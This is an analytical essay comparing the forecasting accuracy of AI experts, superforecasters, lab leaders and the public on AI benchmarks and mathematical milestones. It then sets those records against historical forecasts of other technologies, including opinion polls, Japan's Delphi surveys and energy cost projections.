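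General pessimism about technology therefore can't explain why both groups underestimated AI. The climate results also cast some doubt on the experts' advantage. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on both topics, and their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI and climate experts were different people, but specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own technology, and in AI that tendency happened to make their forecasts more accurate.

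Individual participants were no more accurate than two simple methods: assuming that nothing would change, and extending the current trend. Both methods did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The participants' median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. They may have been slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but they were no more accurate than extending the trend.

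The Forecasting Research Institute also had educated members of the public answer the questions. They scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile. This is the strongest evidence that the public forecasts worse than specialists, but the institute's summary gives the public's score only for all subjects combined.

The public may have done relatively better on AI. Suppose one person gives every unlikely-sounding event a 20% chance and another gives it 2%. When such an event doesn't happen, the first person gets the worse Brier score, 0.04 against 0.0004. When AI reached gold level at the Olympiad, the first person would have scored better, 0.64 against 0.96. A habit of overrating rare events could therefore make someone's overall score much worse but still help on the AI questions, though it is only a guess that the public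 had this habit.

The tournament's AGI forecasts cannot be scored yet. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and AI experts gave 9%. For 2050, they gave about 21% and 46% respectively. Hadshar reports that only five AI experts answered, so a different five could easily have given different figures.

Participants also forecast when an "advanced AI" would appear, meaning a system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against determined questioners, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. The median forecast was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts. The superforecasters gave only a 5% chance to such a system appearing before 2035, so if one appears in the next few years, that will be strong evidence against their forecast.

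The experts' greater accuracy on the four benchmarks does not necessarily make their AGI dates more reliable. The institute found no link between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and how worried they were about long-term risks, including AI, though that analysis did not cover AGI dates.

### Researchers' milestones

Superforecasters were also slow to adjust in an earlier contest. From 2021 to 2023, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmark scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, where the results were at the far upper end of their predicted ranges. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, but superforecasters still underestimated progress. Their LEAP forecasts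 for software tasks in spring 2026 suggest that they may have caught up since.

Researchers have also made large mistakes. In the 2023 ESPAI survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks. The researchers gave most of the tasks an even chance within ten years, but they put proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal 22 years away and solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, 27 years away.

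The 27-year forecast pointed to 2050. In November 2026, a mathematician working with an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The researchers may have pictured an AI solving the problem alone, in which case the proof doesn't quite match their forecast. Even so, few of them probably expected AI to contribute this much within three years. AI could also write simple Python code earlier than researchers had expected in 2022.

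If researchers are well calibrated, half of their milestones should arrive before their 50% dates, so an early arrival is not by itself a sign of bias. Showing that their forecasts are consistently too late would require scoring the whole list, including the tasks not achieved by their dates. In the first ESPAI round, in 2016, for example, researchers expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee by about 2022, but no robot could do so by then.

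### Lab leaders and other fast forecasters

Lab leaders' forecasts are harder to score than answers to a survey. The XPT fixed its questions in advance, but anyone judging lab leaders has to choose from years of interviews and posts, and a critic and an admirer will choose differently. These four forecasts have all come due:

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, August 2023: within two or three years, a model could seem like a well-educated person in conversation | Roughly right |
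| Elon Musk, March 2024: AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Wrong |
| Demis Hassabis, January 2025: Google DeepMind was close to solving a Millennium Prize Problem, and we would see it in a year or a year and a half | Wrong about his company, nearly right about the field |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025: AI would write 90% of code within three to six months | Too early for the software industry as a whole |

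Hassabis's deadline fell in July 2026. His team had spent years on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In September OpenAI announced that one of its models had helped it solve that problem, though a dispute over credit followed. Anyone who had applied Hassabis's forecast to AI in general would have been only about two months too early.

In June 2025 the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who knows the problems deeply, took the opposite view, saying we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about them. Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP panelists cited both men when they explained their forecasts. Those who expected an early solution tended to treat Hassabis's remark as strong evidence, while skeptics ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. In this case Hassabis was closer to what happened, even though he had a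 commercial interest in AI.

People who expected very fast progress have also been wrong. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, had models scoring 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. In August 2025, a commenter noted in *tdko's shortform* that the best score was about 75%. One of the scenario's growth curves also put the 80% time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, at four hours by the end of 2025. When LEAP surveyed its panelists in April 2026, the record was still 1.5 hours.

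### LEAP's first outcomes

In mid-2023, the public's median forecast was that AGI would arrive in two years. That date has passed, but the forecast can't be scored because the answer depends on what respondents meant by AGI. Fluent chatbots already existed when they answered, and two years later no machine could do every job. LEAP's questions are precise enough to score, though few have resolved.

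In summer 2025, when the best score on the FrontierMath benchmark was 19%, panelists forecast what the best score would be at the end of the year. Murphy and colleagues report a median forecast of 31% among experts and 27% among the public, with superforecasters close to the experts. The best score had risen to 29% by August and was still 29% in early November. In December, OpenAI reported a score of about 40% for its GPT-5.2 model.

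All three groups therefore underestimated the result. It fell just inside the typical expert's interquartile range of 23% to 41%, but above the typical member of the public's range of 20% to 35%. A result should land above a calibrated forecaster's upper quartile a quarter of the time, so one such miss is weak evidence against the public. The expert and public medians were also only four points apart. The later dates will be a better test, because the experts' median is 17 points higher than the public's for 2027 (55% against 38%) and 25 points higher for 2030.

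The forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon for the end of 2026 also seem likely to be too low. This horizon is the length of task that METR estimates a model can complete 80% of the time, based on a curve fitted to its results on tasks of different lengths. The median forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey were 3 hours for the public, 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters, and by May a model had reached 3 hours 6 minutes.

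The question is about the longest horizon that any model reaches in the year, so May's result is a minimum. It is already above the public's median, but 18 minutes below the experts' and 24 minutes below the superforecasters'. Companies have released stronger models since May, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the final figure will probably exceed all three medians. The superforecasters' median would then be the closest, but only six minutes closer than the experts'.

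METR may soon struggle to measure such progress. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning the best models succeed at almost all of them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Without enough tasks that models fail, METR can only guess where the curve crosses 80%. That could make it harder to settle when AI first reaches an eight-hour horizon, a date on which the public and the experts disagreed by seven years.

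Measures can also change after people have made their forecasts. LEAP's panelists saw an estimate that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours in September 2024, then forecast the share for 2030. A later version of the same research implied about 4.1% for November 2024. If the 2030 share turns out higher than they forecast, the low starting estimate may explain part of the error.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a forecasting test

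In August and September 2025, LEAP asked for the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help to solve one. These were the experts' answers:

| By the end of | Median | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3–20% |
| 2030 | 20% | 10–50% |
| 2040 | 60% | 30–81% |

Progress then came quickly. In August 2026, *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* (Howlett, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, but had made significant progress on a related problem. Three months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof with Claude, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The proof runs to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge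 published millions of lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step.

The typical expert had thought such an event was unlikely before 2031, but it came about 14 months after the survey. Superforecasters and the public had given largely similar forecasts to the experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, so the proof is little help in ranking the three groups. Individual experts differed more than the groups did. A quarter of them had given at least an even chance of such an event by 2030, and another quarter had given 10% or less.

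People who knew mathematics made the error too. One mathematician on the panel wrote that current AI could apply known techniques but seemed unable to do creative work at this level. Others noted that models solved fewer than 10% of the hardest FrontierMath problems, and one saw little economic incentive to build systems that could solve Millennium problems. Another panelist argued that the Riemann hypothesis was well suited to AI-supported exploration, because computers had already helped to prove the four-color theorem about coloring maps.

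The result is clearer than how LEAP will score these forecasts. LEAP's rules require credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that someone has found a solution. If people found it with the help of AI, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. In December 2026 the Clay institute called the proof historic but withheld the $1 million prize, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026). The prize rules require mathematicians to understand a proof and broadly accept it, and a computer's check doesn't meet that standard.

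LEAP's rules don't require the institute to award the prize, so the institute's statement might already be enough for LEAP to count the proof. If LEAP counts it by the end of 2027, a 10% forecast for that date gets a Brier score of 0.81, which is very bad. If the institute's reports come later, the same forecast gets 0.01, which is excellent, even though the proof is the same.

Some panelists gave low probabilities for 2027 and 2030 because at least two years must pass between the publication of a solution and the award. For the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem to have earned the prize so far, the gap was more than seven years. A panelist who thought the question was about the award could have expected AI to solve a problem in 2026 and still answered 2% for 2027, so a low answer doesn't always mean that the panelist underestimated AI.

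### Why linked surprises prove less than they seem to

AI beat expectations on all four XPT benchmarks, on FrontierMath and in pure mathematics. These forecasting failures have a common cause. Companies built larger language models and trained them to reason, and scores rose on almost every test that depends on language or mathematics. Forecasters would have done well or badly on all of these questions together, depending on whether they expected that development.

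A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose AI progress from 2022 to 2025 could be either fast or slow. If it was fast, each of the four XPT results had a 90% chance of happening, and if it was slow, each had a 5% chance. A forecaster who gave fast progress a 23% chance would then give each result

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.05 ≈ 0.25

or about 25%, close to the AI experts' average. A forecaster who gave fast progress a 5.5% chance would give each result about 10%, close to the superforecasters' average. The chance of seeing all four results depends on whether they share a cause:

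| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Each result | 25% | 10% |
| All four, if unrelated | 1 in 275 | 1 in 11,000 |
| All four, if they depend on fast progress | 15% | 3.6% |

If the four results were unrelated, both groups' views would look very implausible, and the evidence would favor the experts by about 41 to 1. If the results had a shared cause, the evidence favors the experts by about 4 to 1, not much more than the 2.5 to 1 from a single result. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster with the experts' view would then see all four results about one time in seven. The XPT is therefore some evidence that the experts had the better view of AI in 2022, but it can't show that either group was badly calibrated.

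People who always expect fast progress also score well when several related results all arrive surprisingly early, whether or not they have good reasons. Someone who gave 90% to every impressive AI result would have had a Brier score of 0.01 on the four XPT benchmarks, far better than either group. The same person would have scored a much worse 0.81 on both *AI 2027*'s forecast for SWE-bench and Musk's forecast for 2025, so how accurate they look depends on which questions the judge picks.

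To test calibration, researchers need many forecasts whose outcomes don't all depend on the same development, including forecasts of events that seem likely but don't happen. LEAP's questions about driverless taxis and drug sales should help, because regulation, manufacturing and clinical trials can limit both even while AI models improve. Most of these questions resolve in 2027, 2030 or 2040.

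## Who has been better at forecasting other technologies?

Outside AI, the American public has more often expected new technologies too early than too late, at least on the questions pollsters asked. Experts have made large mistakes in both directions. Superforecasters have the best-documented skill, but they showed it on political questions that mostly resolved within a year. The groups can't be ranked because they answered different questions, but the predicted dates have passed for far more of these forecasts than for forecasts about AI.

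### What Americans in 1998 expected of 2025

In 1998 Gallup and USA Today phoned 1,055 Americans and asked for their predictions about 2025, according to CNN's *Americans in 1998 tried to predict 2025. Here's what they got right* (2025). Evans and Saad list the answers in *Futurecasting 2025 Had Mixed Results* but don't score each one. Seven of the questions they report concern technology or medicine. The outcomes below describe the United States at the end of 2025.

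| Prediction for 2025 | Expected it | Outcome | Was the majority right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People routinely live to 100 | 61% | No, life expectancy was about 79 | No |
| A cure for AIDS | 60% | No | No |
| A cure for cancer | 59% | No | No |
| Online shopping replaces physical stores | 56% | No, most retail sales were still in stores | No |
| Widespread remote work | 52% | Yes, if about a fifth of workers counts as widespread | Yes |
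| Mass transportation largely replaces cars | 38% | No | Yes |
| Space travel for ordinary Americans | 29% | No, only a few private passengers had flown | Yes |

The majority was right on three of the seven questions. Someone who had predicted that nothing on the list would happen would have been right on six.

The public did better on other subjects. Most Americans correctly expected a Black president, legal gay marriage and a deadly new disease. Fewer than half expected a nuclear strike, contact with aliens or an economy in which most people worked for themselves, none of which happened. Most wrongly expected a woman president and a higher crime rate. The public was therefore right on six of eight questions, excluding those with no clear answer, such as whether there would be an environmental catastrophe. Across all 15 questions, a majority expected ten of the changes, and four of those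 happened, while none of the other five did.

A hit rate like this is a crude measure because the poll didn't ask for probabilities. If every respondent had thought a cancer cure was 55% likely, all of them would have said yes and been counted as wrong. If they had thought it was 45% likely, all of them would have said no and been counted as right, though their views would have been almost the same.

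The choice of questions matters even more. Evans and Saad recall that Dolly the cloned sheep and the approval of Viagra were recent news in 1998, and several of the questions were about medical breakthroughs. None of the questions they report was about anything like a smartphone. If Gallup had asked about one, many people might have made the opposite mistake and called it unlikely. A poll can show that people expected a famous technology too early, but not that they failed to foresee one that the pollsters also missed.

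### Predictions for 2050

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, has asked Americans about a more distant date. *Optimism Reigns, Technology Plays Key Role* (1999) reports what 1,546 adults expected over the next 50 years, and *Life in 2050* (2010) reports what a new sample of the same size expected over the next 40. The figures combine "definitely" and "probably" answers, and a dash means neither report gives a figure for 1999.

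| Development by about 2050 | 1999 | 2010 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers converse like humans | – | 81% | Happened |
| Most energy comes from sources other than coal, oil and gas | – | 74% | Not yet |
| A cure for cancer | 81% | 71% | Not yet |
| Artificial limbs outperform natural ones | – | 66% | Not yet |
| Astronauts land on Mars | 76% | 63% | Not yet |
| Paper money disappears | – | 63% | Not yet |
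| Gasoline cars disappear | – | 54% | Not yet |
| Ordinary people travel in space | 57% | 53% | Depends on "ordinary" |
| Cloning brings back an extinct animal | – | 51% | Disputed |
| Human cloning | 50% | 48% | No confirmed case |
| Brain scans reveal what people are thinking | – | 42% | Partly |

It is too early to calculate a hit rate, because a prediction for 2050 can come true early but can't be proven wrong until then. Any list of the predictions that have already come true will therefore make the public look more accurate than it is.

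The clearest success is a forecast about AI. Four in five Americans expected computers to converse like humans by 2050. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people who held five-minute text chats with a human and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took the model for the human 73% of the time. The technology arrived 25 years before the poll's date, but the poll doesn't show how soon people expected it.

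Mind-reading by brain scan was the least expected item in the table, and scientists have partly achieved it. In 2023 researchers at the University of Texas used scans to reconstruct the gist of stories that people were hearing or imagining. In 2010, 31% of college graduates expected brain scans to reveal thoughts, compared with 50% of people who hadn't attended college. Graduates were also more doubtful about a Mars landing, so education seems to have made people more skeptical in general rather than better at picking which technologies would succeed.

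Between the two polls, the share expecting a cancer cure fell by 10 points and the share expecting a Mars landing fell by 13. Both polls set the deadline at about 2050, so people who had seen little progress had good reason to be less confident in the later poll, when less time remained. But Americans were gloomier about most things in 2010, soon after a financial crisis, and the share who were optimistic about their own family's future had fallen by 17 points.

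Whether the public was right about space travel depends on how the prediction is worded. Axios' *Prognosticating in 1999* (2026) counts civilian travel to space among the things Americans correctly foresaw in 1999. Yet the majority who doubted in 1998 that ordinary Americans would travel in space by 2025 also look right, because the few private passengers so far have mostly been rich people or their guests.

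Predicting when a technology will be invented is different from predicting when it will be widely used. Online shopping already existed in 1998, and Americans correctly expected it to grow but wrongly expected it to replace stores by 2025. People would make the same mistake about AI if they correctly predicted a system that can do most jobs but expected it to take over those jobs sooner than it did.

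### Japan's surveys of experts

Japan has the longest record of expert forecasts. Since 1971 its government has run a Delphi survey about every five years, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again. Each survey lists hundreds of possible developments, and the experts say when in the next 30 years they expect each one. The first survey listed 644 developments and the fifth, published in 1992, listed 1,149.

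Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, describes how panels of experts checked the first five surveys at the end of 2009. About 70% of the topics had at least partly come true. A Japanese research institute gives the results roughly 20 years after each survey, in 未来工学研究所's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011):

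| Survey | Fully came true | Partly came true | Did not come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The fall from 28% to 10% doesn't mean that Japanese experts became worse forecasters, because the mix of topics also changed. In the first survey, experts expected 24% of the topics to come true relatively soon, compared with 2% in the fifth. Topics about the widespread use of a technology also became more common after the first two surveys, and the panels often judged those to have partly come true.

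Whether the experts' predicted dates were too early or too late depends on how one treats these partial successes. Yokoo writes that the forecasts normally look 15 to 20 years ahead. Experts answered the fifth survey in 1991, so if their dates were about right, roughly half of its topics should have come true by the 2009 check. Only 10% fully had, which makes the dates look much too early. Counting partial successes raises the figure to 68%, which makes them look slightly too late. Yokoo did not compare predicted years with actual ones because it is often hard to say what year something came true.

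The panels were sometimes generous. At the end of 2009 they judged that AI "that mimicks the thought process in the brain" had partly arrived, eight years ahead of the experts' date, though few people would have said so at the time. A verdict of "did not come true" can also mislead. In 1977 experts expected people to be programming computers by voice by 1996, and the panels later judged that this had failed for lack of demand. People can now program by talking to an AI agent, so the forecast was about 30 years too early rather than simply wrong.

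The experts kept pushing back some of their dates. In 1977 they expected that by 1993, 16 years later, there would be a practical way to stop cancer from spreading through the body. In 1992 they expected it in 2007 or 2011 (the topic appeared in two fields), 15 or 19 years later. In the ninth survey, which ended in 2010, they expected scientists to have a method by 2023 and doctors to be using it generally by 2032. The expected wait stayed at about 15 to 20 years for more than three decades, as in the old joke about human-level AI. The experts also repeatedly pushed back their dates for city-wide traffic control and large, efficient solar cells.

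In other cases the experts' dates were far too late. In the sixth survey, they gave 2015 as the date for cloning livestock from ordinary body cells. Scientists announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997, just after the experts had answered. In the fifth survey, experts had dated 46 life-science topics after 2010, but 29 of them had at least partly come true by the end of 2009. In energy and space, only one or two topics arrived early.

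Yokoo thinks the Delphi method contributes to surprises like Dolly because it reports the median answer and hides the few experts who saw a breakthrough coming. Showing people the group's answers also makes their forecasts more alike. In *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba found that a second round of answers in Japan's tenth survey moved the median date for about 20% of topics, generally two or three years later. The range of answers also shrank on about half of the topics, to around five years. Later dates would have helped with topics like cancer, but a five-year range is very narrow for forecasts that can miss by decades.

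未来工学研究所's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) covers the sixth and seventh surveys, along with topics from the fifth that had not come true by 2009. It reports that about 70% of these 1,596 topics had at least partly come true. That is close to the earlier result, but it combines full and partial successes, so it also doesn't show whether the experts' dates were too early.

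### Do the most expert people expect too much?

The Japanese surveys treat experts as one group, but people who know a subject best may also be the most optimistic about it. Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, examined a 1993 German Delphi survey and a 1998 Austrian one, in which respondents rated their own knowledge of each topic. Those who rated their knowledge higher gave more optimistic answers. Among those with the highest self-ratings, people in business were more optimistic than people in universities or public administration, especially about whether an innovation would succeed, how new it was and whether it could bring economic leadership.

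Tichy thinks specialists are biased because they are personally involved in their technology and underestimate how hard it will be to finish it and get people to use it. The bias was largest for organizational innovations and for the least novel innovations, where specialists may have paid too little attention to practical obstacles. Tichy still considers self-ratings a reasonable way to choose experts, but recommends mixing top specialists with people who know less.

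Few of the Austrian forecasts can have reached their target dates by 2002, so "too optimistic" in that survey must mostly mean more optimistic than less specialized respondents, rather than more optimistic than events justified. The pattern still fits LEAP's experts, who mostly expect faster AI progress than the public does, and it applies directly to lab leaders, who are top specialists working in business.

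### Reviews of published forecasts

The most memorable forecasts are a poor sample for judging forecasters' accuracy. People still repeat a manufacturer's 1955 prediction that homes would have nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners within ten years, but they rarely quote the dull forecasts that came true. Forecasters seldom provide a fuller record. Hines (2009) admits in *How accurate are your forecasts* that professional futurists "often lack credible responses to the accuracy question".

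Reviewers can avoid this by scoring a complete list. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published 100 technical innovations that they thought were very likely by 2000. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright had a panel judge them. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communications had come true on time, compared with fewer than half in other fields. Albright attributes the difference to steady improvement in the underlying components, which made computers and communications easier to predict.

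Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) compared forecasts by method and time span in *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts*. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones and were the best at predicting when something would happen. Expert forecasts had the largest share of predicted events that eventually happened. Overall, forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late.

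Forecasts about computers did unusually well here too, and in Japan the share of topics that fully came true was high in information technology and low in transport and energy. Most of the successes were about faster, cheaper and better-connected machines, so they give only limited support to AI experts' timelines. Predicting when human-level AI will arrive also requires knowing what those machines will be able to do, and early AI researchers often got that wrong.

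### Solar panels and nuclear reactors

Energy costs make a good test of forecasting because anyone can check them later. *Comparing expert elicitation and model based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* checks experts' forecasts from various past years, and forecasts that statistical models would have produced in those years, against actual costs in 2019. The models' median forecasts were closer to the actual costs than the experts' were, and the models' forecast ranges included the actual costs more often. Both sets of forecasts underestimated progress for almost all the technologies.

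The models can be very simple. *How predictable is technological progress?*, a 2015 paper on one of them, assumes that a technology's cost changes each year by a steady average amount plus a random shock:

log *c*ₜ₊₁ = log *c*ₜ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

Here *c*ₜ is the cost in year *t*, *μ* is the average yearly change (negative if the cost is falling), and *n*ₜ is that year's shock. Forecasters estimate *μ* and the typical size of the shocks from past data. To forecast 20 years ahead, they add 20*μ* to today's figure and give a range that widens as the shocks accumulate. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) tests the method on historical data for many technologies, so its users know how large its errors usually are, which is rarely true of an expert's opinion.

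Experts may avoid forecasting steep falls in cost because such forecasts sound absurd. In Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper*, a researcher named Gambhir says that experts risk ridicule if they predict an 80% fall in cost over ten years, even though solar power has already had one. Many people would accept a forecast of a steady 15% decline each year but reject one of an 80% fall over ten years, although the two are roughly equivalent (0.85¹⁰ is about 0.2).

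Published projections for solar power have been far too cautious. A study of cost projections for solar, wind and batteries, reported by pv magazine, found that about half of the projections for 2050 were already level with current prices. In some, building a large solar plant in 2050 costs about 30% more than it does today.

Forecasters made the opposite error with nuclear power. For several decades, US cost forecasts were too low by a factor of about three. A plausible reason is that factories make solar panels by the million and can improve them constantly, while companies build reactors one at a time on large construction sites. Because experts have erred in both directions, adding or subtracting a few years would not reliably correct their forecasts. So far, experts have mostly underestimated AI, as they did solar power, but robots and power plants for data centers could face some of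 the same obstacles as reactors.

### What superforecasters have shown

Superforecasters earned their title in a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers recruited thousands of volunteers to give probabilities for events such as elections, conflicts and treaties. After each year, Tetlock and Mellers put the best performers in teams.

In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than other participants looking 100 days ahead. About 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2% from one year to the next. Only about 2% would have if the scores were pure luck, so their skill was real. The other participants were also volunteers, keen enough to forecast world politics in their spare time, so the gap between superforecasters and ordinary adults could be wider.

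Most of the questions resolved within a year, and participants could revise their forecasts whenever news arrived. Frequent revision was one of the habits that set superforecasters apart, but it helps much less when someone has to say today when AGI will arrive, because most of the relevant news won't exist for years.

Small errors also compound in long-range technology forecasts. Suppose one person expects the cost of a technology to fall by 10% a year and another expects 15%. Their forecasts differ by only about 6% after one year, but after 20 years the first person's figure is more than three times the second's. A tournament of one-year questions would barely distinguish between the two forecasters.

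A little evidence covers longer periods, though it doesn't come from superforecasters. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Knowledge of a subject can therefore improve forecasts even decades ahead, but only on some subjects, and it is hard to know in advance which ones.

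No one has shown that superforecasters usually overestimate or usually underestimate technological progress. Their main scored technology forecasts come from the 2022 tournament, where they underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in clean hydrogen and carbon removal.

### Experts and lay people on similar questions

That tournament is also the closest thing to a direct test of experts against the public. Outside it, nobody seems to have asked both groups the same technology questions with specific dates and later scored their answers, even on energy costs.

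Around 1970, researchers interviewed 9,000 people in ten countries about the year 2000. In TRANSCEND's *Humankind 2050*, the sociologist Johan Galtung later made the well-known claim that the interviewees' predictions had been far better than the experts'. He gives no scores. The predictions he mentions are about pollution, inequality, violence and the breakdown of families, so they are little help in judging whether the public or experts better predict when a technology will be invented.

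A rougher comparison is possible, because Japan's fifth survey and Gallup's 1998 poll covered some of the same subjects:

| Subject | Japanese experts (1992) | American public (1998) | By the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | A vaccine by 2003 | 60% expected a cure for AIDS by 2025 | Neither |
| Cancer | Practical measures against its spread by 2007 or 2011 | 59% expected a cure by 2025 | Neither |
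| Space | Tourist trips around the Earth by 2016 | 29% expected space travel for ordinary Americans by 2025 | A few private passengers |

Both groups expected progress against the two diseases too soon. The experts forecast something easier than a complete cure, but their dates were 14 to 22 years before Gallup's deadline, so specialist knowledge did not make them noticeably more cautious. Both groups were roughly right about space travel, because the experts forecast that trips would exist and the public doubted that such trips would become ordinary.

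Both groups may have expected too much of medicine because they wanted it to advance. Hines describes research by Philipp Ecken and two colleagues on "desirability bias", which leads both experts and lay people to overrate the chance of events they want and underrate the chance of events they don't. This can't be the public's only bias, because in the same 1998 poll most Americans also expected more crime and terrorism, and three-quarters expected a deadly new disease.
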